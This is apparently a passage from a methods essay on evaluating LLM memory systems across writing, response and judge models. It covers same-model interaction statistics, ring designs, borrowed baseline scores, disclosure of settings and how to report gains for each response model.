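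| Writing model | GPT-5.6 Luna answers | Gemini 3 Flash answers | DeepSeek V4 Flash answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.34 | 92.79 | 93.18 | 92.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.95 | 91.17 | 93.12 | 92.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.01 | 92.86 | 92.73 | 92.53 |
| Mean | 92.10 | 92.27 | 93.01 | 92.46 |

Gemini's average results in the two roles predict a score of 92.08 + 92.27 − 92.46, or 91.89, with its own documents. It scored 91.17, so its interaction is −0.72. The same calculation gives −0.07 for GPT-5.6 Luna and −0.35 for DeepSeek, so none of the three shows a same-model advantage. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest with its own documents, but the other response models also did well with them.

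Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If we treat the nine scores as independent, the average interaction of −0.38 has a margin of error of about 0.6, so a true advantage of perhaps a quarter of a point is still possible.

The real uncertainty may be larger, because the questions come from only ten conversations and each writing model processed each conversation once. A single fact omitted by a writing model could make several answers worse. In a separate test, removing access to the original messages lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Resampling whole conversations gave an interval from −11.7 to −6.1, while treating the questions as independent would have given about −10.3 to −6.9.

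Each cell is also a single run. *ContextFact* gives some idea of how much repeated runs can differ. Its full method, with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, scored 87.27% in the main experiment and 86.75% in a separate grid experiment. This half-point difference is about as large as the interactions in SoMem's grid.

Results for individual questions would give more precise estimates. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the writing model listed first. For models a and b, an evaluator can calculate for each question

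$$c_i = \big[y_i(a,a) - y_i(b,a)\big] - \big[y_i(a,b) - y_i(b,b)\big].$$

The average of these values is positive if the models do better with their own text than the writing and response effects predict. Question difficulty cancels out, as in other paired comparisons. In another of SoMem's tests, which removed a short file of key facts, pairing lowered the standard error of the change in accuracy from 1.13 points to 0.66.

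### Little room for an advantage

The models scored above 91%, so a better match between writing and response model could have corrected fewer than 9% of their answers. In a more extreme case, *SkillCraft* (2026) crossed four models on eight tasks, and all four completed every task with Claude's skills, so Claude could not have done better with its own skills than the others did.

SoMem's response models also depend less on the writing model than most, because they can read the original messages. With GPT-6 Luna in both roles, removing the topic documents lowered accuracy only from 88.96% to 86.04%. If the documents contribute only about three points, any same-model advantage in using them is probably small. Yang and colleagues' preregistered crossed design had a similar problem, since its 0.038 bound applied to memories that provided almost no benefit.

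The writing model can still affect one response model's score more than another's. Qwen 3.8 Flash answered from all three sets of documents but wrote none. It scored 93.25% with GPT-5.6 Luna's documents and 90.13% with DeepSeek's, while the other response models' scores each differed by less than half a point between the same two sets. Averaging over response models would hide most of DeepSeek's disadvantage with Qwen, and testing each model only on its own documents would miss it completely.

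### Studies that did find an advantage

*ContextFact*'s five-by-five grid also shows almost no same-model advantage on LoCoMo. The average diagonal interaction is +0.02 points for the full method and +0.23 for a simpler version.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, found a large interaction between writing and response models. Seven models each received a question and some retrieved paragraphs, and wrote notes on the evidence without stating the answer. Each model then answered using its own notes and those of every other model. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures their word overlap with a reference answer. Models scored 13.7 points higher with their own notes than with other models' notes on HotpotQA, and 25.9 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions that require several facts. The average interactions on the diagonal, where models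 use their own notes, are slightly smaller, at 11.7 and 22.2 points, because they are measured against an overall mean that includes the diagonal.

The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because there were only 34 questions per dataset, but gaps this large across seven models are hard to explain by chance. The result may differ from those on LoCoMo because the type of text is different. SoMem and *ContextFact* write their memories before anyone asks a question, while the *Rosetta Memory* notes are closer to unfinished reasoning. In one example from the paper, the model wrote down which director's birth year was missing and that the next step was to look it up. The model that made this plan may be better than others at completing it.

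When small trained models rewrote the notes, the same-model gap fell to about zero on both datasets, and average F1 on HotpotQA rose from 29.7 to 57.3. This fits the explanation, since the rewriting removed many search plans and expressions of doubt. But the rewriting also adapted the notes to each response model, so the result doesn't show which change closed the gap.

Advantages also appear in tests of skills. In *SkillMentor* (2026), a mentor model learns to write skills by working with one particular model. The paper crosses eight such models. Weaker models always gained less from skills developed with a stronger model than from skills developed with themselves. For stronger models, skills developed with a weaker model often worked nearly as well as their own, and occasionally better. Because the mentor writes the skills, the advantage presumably comes from practice with a model's mistakes,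 not from familiar wording.

*WikiSkill* (2026) has an example of the opposite. On the OfficeQA benchmark, skills written by the small model Qwen3.5-4B lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised the score of the larger Qwen3.6-27B from 42.1% to 52.9%. A small model may be able to write a good procedure that it can't follow reliably.

A model can have a positive interaction with its own text and still score higher with another model's. *Work2Skill* (2026) crossed GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B on 64 computer tasks. Both models did better with GPT-5.5's skills than with Qwen's, but GPT-5.5 gained more, so both diagonal interactions are positive. GPT-5.5 probably gained more because a stronger model can make more use of good instructions.

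### From scores to method gains

With GPT-6 Luna in both roles, SoMem scored 88.96% on LoCoMo, 2.66 points more than the best baseline, E-mem. With Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash in both roles, SoMem scored 2.2 to 3.8 points higher than with GPT-6 Luna. The choice of models therefore appears to matter about as much as the choice between SoMem and E-mem. This comparison is loose because the other models' runs used their own settings for building and searching memory.

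The researchers keep those runs out of their ranking, which avoids the mismatch of response models that inflated Cognis's headline lead.

SoMem's grid also can't show whether SoMem's lead over E-mem would hold with other models, because it has no scores for E-mem. To check this, an evaluator needs the difference between the two methods' scores in every cell.

If the baseline has no writing model, one baseline score per response model is enough, as in He and colleagues' comparison of memory systems with plain retrieval. Subtracting it changes every score for that response model by the same amount, so the interactions stay the same.

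*ContextFact* tests one part of its method with every pairing of writing model and response model. The simpler version of the method stores only facts, while the full version adds descriptions of people, objects and events that recur across sessions. These descriptions raised accuracy in all 25 pairings, by an average of 1.1 points. The largest and smallest gains both occurred with Claude Sonnet 5.0 as the response model. It gained 2.60 points with memories from Qwen3.5-27B and 0.06 points, or one question, with memories from OpenAI's Sol 6.1.

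Much of that variation could be chance. In the main experiment, with Qwen3.5-27B in both roles, the descriptions made 68 wrong answers right and 50 right answers wrong, a net gain of 1.2 points with a margin of error of about 1.4. The agreement across 25 pairings is better evidence than any single gain, but much weaker than 25 independent tests would be, because all the pairings use the same questions and each writing model's memories appear in five of them.

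### Adding judges and question effects

A judge can be a third factor in the grid. If the evaluator has saved the answers, a second judge only has to grade them again, so the nine combinations in SoMem's grid would produce 18 scores without any new memories or answers. The formula becomes

$$\text{score}(w,r,j) = \mu + W_w + R_r + J_j + (WR)_{wr} + (WJ)_{wj} + (RJ)_{rj} + (WRJ)_{wrj}.$$

The judge effect J measures how strict or generous a judge is overall, and it can be large. On a test with longer conversations, SoMem passed 69.3% of the questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 84.1% with GPT-6 Sol.

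The term RJ represents a judge's preference for one response model's answers. With a single judge, this preference becomes part of the response effect. It raises that model's scores with every set of documents, so it can't create a false same-model advantage unless it also depends on the writing model. If GPT-4o-mini favored GPT-5.6 Luna because both come from OpenAI, Luna's whole column would rise, but that column has the lowest mean of the three.

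*CyclicJudge* (2026) uses a simpler formula for a design in which the same judges score every answer. The formula gives each judge a fixed offset from the panel's average and treats all interactions as noise. This is enough to correct for strict and generous judges, but an evaluator looking for self-preference needs to estimate the interactions separately.

With results for each question, a mixed-effects model can estimate the model effects and the variation between questions together. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions as random draws, as Miller does, but treats language models as fixed, because evaluators usually choose them deliberately. Applied to a grid of writing and response models, this gives

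$$y_i(w,r) = \mu + W_w + R_r + I_{wr} + q_i + (qW)_{iw} + (qR)_{ir} + \text{noise}.$$

The term q is the difficulty of question i. qW covers cases where one writing model left out a fact that the question needs, so every response model does worse on it. qR covers questions that one response model finds unusually hard. For LoCoMo, the formula should also include an effect for each conversation.

When accuracy is close to 100%, a logistic version is often better because it measures effects on the odds of a right answer. It treats a rise from 92% to 94%, which removes a quarter of the errors, as larger than a rise from 50% to 52%. Repeating each run would help separate real interactions from noise.

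### When a full grid costs too much

Testing every pairing of k models requires building k sets of memories and answering the questions k² times. For SoMem with GPT-6 Luna on LoCoMo, building the memories cost about $119 and answering the questions about $111, before discounts for repeated input. At those prices, testing five models, each only with its own memories, would cost about $1,150, while testing all 25 pairings would cost about $3,370.

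A cheaper design arranges the models in a ring. Each model answers once from its own text and once from the next model's, with the last model using the first one's text. Each model therefore writes once and responds once in both the own-text and other-text sets of scores. Taking the difference between the two sets' averages cancels the writing and response effects and leaves an estimate of the average same-model gap. For five models, this takes ten rounds of answering and would cost about $1,700.

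On SoMem's nine scores, the two possible rings give gaps of −0.56 and −0.58 points, and the full grid gives −0.57. The match is less close with *ContextFact*'s five models, where a ring that passes each model's memories to the next model listed in the paper gives +0.35 and the full grid gives +0.03. A ring can therefore detect a gap as large as the one in *Rosetta Memory*, but it isn't reliable for differences of a few tenths of a point.

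An evaluator's choice of pairings matters as much as their number. *SkillRevise* (2026) tested four models on 57 tasks, once with skills each model had written itself and once with a shared set from GPT-5.5. All four did better with their own, by 14 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 26 for Qwen3.6-Plus, even though the test included only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, which should have favored its skills. But none of the four used another's skills, so the eight scores can't separate how well each model writes skills from how well its own skills suit it. Four more runs, with each model using the skills of the next in a ring, would let an evaluator estimate the average advantage of using a model's own skills over another's.

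## How to report and read results under several models

Testing every pairing of models is often too expensive, but a few extra runs are enough for a useful report. Readers need to know how much the new method gains under each response model and which models filled the other roles.

### One gain per response model

*Chain-of-Memory* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) comes close to this. Its method stores each chat message word for word, retrieves the messages most similar to a question, and links them into chains, adding a message only if it resembles both the question and the chain so far. One baseline, reranking, instead uses a separate model to score each retrieved message against the question. The researchers ran their method and every baseline with two response models. These are the LongMemEval results.

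| Response model | Reranking | Chain-of-Memory | Gain | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.7% | 74.2% | +11.5 | 5.8 to 17.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.2% | 76.4% | +13.2 | 7.6 to 18.8 |

The paper gives no intervals. The intervals in the table assume the two scores in each row are independent measurements on 500 questions, and paired intervals would probably be narrower. The gain is clearly positive in both rows. The 1.7-point difference between the gains has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it isn't evidence that Qwen benefits more.

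A second table should list the models and settings behind these scores. For Chain-of-Memory, it would look like this.

| Role | Model or setting |
|---|---|
| Writing model | None; the store holds the original messages |
| Embedding model | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
| Response models | GPT-4o-mini; Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off |
| Answer extractor | None; the judge reads the whole reply |
| Judge | Apparently the same model that wrote the answer |

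The last entry affects how to read the gains. Both methods in each row have the same judge, so comparing them is fair. Between rows, the response model and the judge seem to change together. Grading all the saved answers with one fixed judge would separate their effects.

The table should also include the strongest baseline. Xu and colleagues report gains of 7.5 to 10.4 points over the strongest baselines, but those figures compare Chain-of-Memory with plain retrieval of single messages. On LoCoMo, giving the response model the full history worked better than retrieval. Chain-of-Memory beat the full history by only 1.0 point with GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 with Qwen, and those differences could be due to chance.

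### Why every row needs its own baseline

If a lab compares its new method under a second response model, r′, with the baseline's old score under r, the apparent gain is

$$S(\text{new},r')-S(\text{baseline},r)=D(r')+\big[S(\text{baseline},r')-S(\text{baseline},r)\big].$$

The part in brackets is the baseline's own change, which has nothing to do with the new method.

The same arithmetic applies to any component. When Xu and colleagues switched to an OpenAI embedding model on LoCoMo, Chain-of-Memory fell from 71.0% to 70.1%, while retrieval rose from 61.9% to 65.1% (assuming both retrieval figures are for single messages). Chain-of-Memory's gain over retrieval was therefore 5.1 points with the new model. Reusing the old retrieval score would have inflated it to 8.2.

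In *T-Mem*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) added several rows without a baseline. Their system stores each memory with descriptions of future situations in which it might matter. For instance, a colleague's seafood allergy should come up when the user asks where to take the team for dinner. With GPT-4.1-mini as the writing model and GPT-4o-mini as the response model and judge, T-Mem scored 80.3% on LoCoMo. A rival system, HyperMem, scored 77.0% when they reran it.

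Guo and colleagues then replaced T-Mem's writing model with Qwen3-32B, and its score fell to 75.5%. Four other combinations of OpenAI models scored between 78.3% and 84.9%. They conclude that T-Mem's advantage doesn't depend on any single model. But they didn't rerun HyperMem with these models, so the results show only that T-Mem runs with other models. T-Mem's score with Qwen is below HyperMem's original 77.0%, but HyperMem might also do worse with Qwen, in which case T-Mem could still lead.

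### Scores borrowed from other papers

Many papers save money by listing their rivals' published scores. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) does so but explains the risk. The paper describes a memory system that keeps the original messages and links each extracted fact to its source. It names the writing model, response model and judge for each run. On LoCoMo, Eywa scored 90.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the writing and response model, 88.8% with GPT-4o and 84.1% with Kimi K2.5. GPT-4o was the judge in all three runs.

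A separate table gives published scores for nine other systems, from 55.3% to 93.0%. Joshi warns that it "should not be read as a single leaderboard", because the systems used different writing models, response models, judges, prompts and amounts of retrieved text.

The writing model alone can make a large difference. Qwen3-32B scored 69.1% with Eywa memories that it had written itself and 79.7% with memories written by Sonnet. (Joshi reports these runs separately because their scoring differed from the main runs'.)

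The same system can have very different published scores. Joshi's table lists the memory system Zep at 59.2% on LoCoMo, a figure from the developers of MemOS, a rival system. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Zep at 75.1%, a figure from Zep's own evaluation. A new method that scored 70% would beat Zep by about 11 points in the first table and lose by about 5 in the second.

T-Mem scores higher than HyperMem on LoCoMo when both use the same set-up. It leads by 3.3 points with the standard set-up, which uses GPT-4o-mini as the response model and asks for answers of no more than five or six words. It leads by 1.0 point with the set-up HyperMem's developers used, which has a stronger response model, GPT-4.1-mini, and a seven-step prompt that encourages long answers. HyperMem's published score of 92.7% is 12.5 points above T-Mem's 80.3%, but HyperMem's score comes from its developers'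 set-up and T-Mem's from the standard one. Changing the set-up moved HyperMem's score by 15.7 points, nearly five times T-Mem's 3.3-point lead.

### What the papers disclose

All four papers name their main models, but they differ in how they chose them and in what they reran.

| System | Writing model | Response models | Judge | Rival systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Memory | None | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-32B | Apparently the response model | Rerun with both |
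| Eywa | Same as the response model in the main runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4o | Published scores |
| MemMachine | Mostly none; stores original messages | Several OpenAI models | GPT-4o-mini | Mostly published; Mem0 rerun |
| T-Mem | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | HyperMem rerun; others published |

The T-Mem row describes its main LoCoMo comparison. T-Mem uses each benchmark's official response model and judge, which makes its scores easier to compare with those in older papers. On LoCoMo-Plus, a harder version of LoCoMo, the official judge is a model from another company, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

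Wang and colleagues document MemMachine thoroughly. They list the embedding model, reranker, response models and judge, and recommend saving the answer to every question. But all the response models and the judge come from OpenAI, so the results can't show whether the system would work as well with Claude or Qwen.

They did rerun their own baseline when testing an optional search agent, which can split a question into parts or search repeatedly. On EpBench, a set of 546 questions about long stories, the agent raised the score by 1.9 points with GPT-4o-mini and lowered it by 1.6 with GPT-5-mini. These are net changes of about ten and nine questions, so the reversal could easily be chance.

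Another of their results shows why only the model should change between rows. They report that retrieving more messages eventually hurt GPT-5 but not GPT-5-mini. However, the GPT-5 runs used an older prompt and a different way of indexing messages. In those runs, accuracy rose from 87.0% with 20 messages to 91.2% with 30, then fell to 89.0% with 50. With the same prompt and indexing as GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 improved steadily, from 89.6% to 90.2% to 91.4%.

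### Settings behind a model's name

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same benchmark but use different prompts and settings. The research group Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The libraries used different prompts and three different default values for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When Epoch AI varied these settings for one model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, although chance could explain that spread.

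Other settings had larger effects. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that gives a model its tools and instructions moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The company hosting an open model also affected results. Some hosts cut answers short, and one ignored the setting for how much the model should reason, so all three levels performed the same.

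The Decoder, a news site, wrote that developers rarely disclose such variables, though Epoch AI's analysis doesn't measure how often they do. Incomplete disclosure also doesn't mean that scores are inflated. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores closely matched those from its independent runs.

Official guidance now covers many of these settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators record the model version, provider, exact code version, prompts and scoring settings. It also recommends that they keep full logs from both the tested model and the judge, report uncertainty, and check the judge against human ratings. The guidance builds on a US draft that NIST opened for comment until March 31, 2026.

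The guidance is mainly about testing models, so it doesn't specify how many response models a comparison of methods needs. It does state that all outputs should have the same graders and scoring criteria, which would rule out letting each response model grade its own answers.

### Choosing the models

The response models should come from different developers, because models from one developer may share training data and tendencies. They should also differ in ability. The coding notes in *REM* helped the three weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones, so a test of only weak or only strong models would have missed one of these effects.

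At least one response model should be unrelated to both the writing model and the judge. Otherwise, part of a gain could come from a response model doing better on familiar text or from the judge favoring answers by related models. None of the four papers meets this condition in its main results. A model that also wrote the reference answers should be left out of the ranking, as in CroissantMiner.

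Evaluators should choose the models before they see any results. Suppose a method has no effect, so each model's result is equally likely to favor the method or the baseline, and the results are independent. A lab that tests three models has a 12.5% chance of getting three results that favor the method. A lab that tests six and reports only the best three has a 66% chance of reporting three favorable results.

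The lab can prevent this by writing down the models, versions and main comparison in advance. The International Network calls this preregistration best practice and describes it as documenting and approving the experiments and a draft report before work on the tested model begins. If a model later proves unusable, the lab can keep its row in the table and explain what went wrong.

Researchers can also choose which settings to report. Chain-of-Memory has a threshold that controls when a chain stops growing. With Qwen on LongMemEval, it scored 74.0%, 76.4% and 70.1% at three thresholds, and the main results use the best one. At the worst threshold, its lead over plain retrieval would be 4.1 points instead of 10.4. The International Network recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting results on another. The baseline should get a similar amount of tuning.

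### How much agreement is worth

If a method has no real effect and the results are independent, all k models favor it with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^k,$$

which is 12.5% for three models and 3.1% for five. Five models in agreement therefore look like fairly strong evidence.

But the models normally answer the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain many questions that suit the new method, every model's gain goes up. To see how much this matters, we can write the measured gain under model r as U + E_r, where U is luck in the choice of questions, which all models share, and E_r is luck specific to that model. We assume that both vary by the same amount and are symmetric around zero.

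All the gains are positive only if every E_r is greater than −U. There are k + 1 independent values here, −U and the k values of E_r, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. So the probability that all models agree in favor of the method is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or 25% for three models and 16.7% for five. The equal split between shared and separate luck is only an example, but it makes unanimous agreement among five models more than five times as likely.

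Chain-of-Memory beat all seven baselines with both response models on both benchmarks. Like *ContextFact*'s 25 pairings, these 28 wins aren't independent, because many share the same questions and the same Chain-of-Memory answers.

A better summary averages the gain on each question over the k models:

$$\bar d_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_r d_i(r).$$

The spread of these averages across questions gives an interval for the mean gain that accounts for the models sharing the same questions. On LoCoMo, the evaluator should also resample whole conversations. For more complex designs, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Any interval from the same few models still describes only those models and may not hold for others a reader might use.

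### Mean, worst case or every row

The mean gain is useful if the tested models resemble the ones people will use, but it can be far from every tested model's result. In *MemDelta*'s comparison of full history with retrieval, the mean change across the three response models was −4.7 points, but one model gained 14.0 and another lost 30.7.

The worst case matters more to someone who can't control which model will run, or for whom a loss would be serious. The International Network similarly suggests using averages to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk.

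The worst case also tends to look worse as the number of models grows. Suppose a method truly gains 2 points with every model, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 2 points. The lowest of three measured gains will average about +0.3, and the lowest of ten about −1.1, so a lab that tests more models would seem to have a less reliable method.

Reporting every row avoids both problems and lets readers find the model closest to their own. The mean and the lowest gain can go underneath, each with an interval. If the lab wants a headline number, it should choose one before running the tests.

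### Objections to running more models

Cost is the most practical objection to testing several models, though a second response model is fairly cheap for methods that store the original text. Chain-of-Memory and reranking together used about 19,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o-mini, or about 10 million for all 500 LongMemEval questions. The memory system A-Mem, which has a model write and link notes, used about 166 million with Qwen. Freezing A-Mem's memories would avoid most of that token use for each additional response model, as it did in SoMem's grid. If the budget is still too small, rerunning the strongest baseline with every model is more useful than rerunning many weak baselines with one.

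A weak model may be unable to use a method at all. That result is useful to anyone planning to run the method on a small model, even if it seems unfair to the method. A lab that wants to exclude such models can set a minimum score in advance on a separate test, but it shouldn't drop a model because the method's gain was small. Xu and colleagues ran one such test, giving each response model only the passages that contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 80.2% and Qwen 81.8%, so both could answer most questions when they had the right information. Results from a model that scored 30% on this test would be weak evidence about the quality of a memory system.

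Models also go out of date, sometimes before a paper appears. An old model still helps readers compare new results with earlier papers, but at least one row should use a current model. A stronger model may need the method less. When Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole chat history, it scored 89.2% on LongMemEval, compared with 76.4% for Chain-of-Memory with Qwen. Gemini used about 14 times as many tokens, and Xu and colleagues didn't test it with Chain-of-Memory, so the method might still save money or raise Gemini's score. If a lab publishes the text that each method gave to the response model, others can add rows for newer models.

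Testing more response models also can't reveal a fault that affects all of them, such as an answer missing from the stored memories, just as agreement among seven search generators couldn't rule out a shared leak. Joshi ran Eywa on LongMemEval with GPT-4o in every role and traced its 59 wrong answers. The extractor had missed the fact in 12 cases, the search didn't find it in 27, and the system found it but dropped it before building the final prompt in another 12. Eywa's search doesn't use a language model, so a new response model would receive the same incomplete prompts for all 51 questions. Joshi publishes the retrieved text and the answer for each question, so other researchers can look for such gaps directly.
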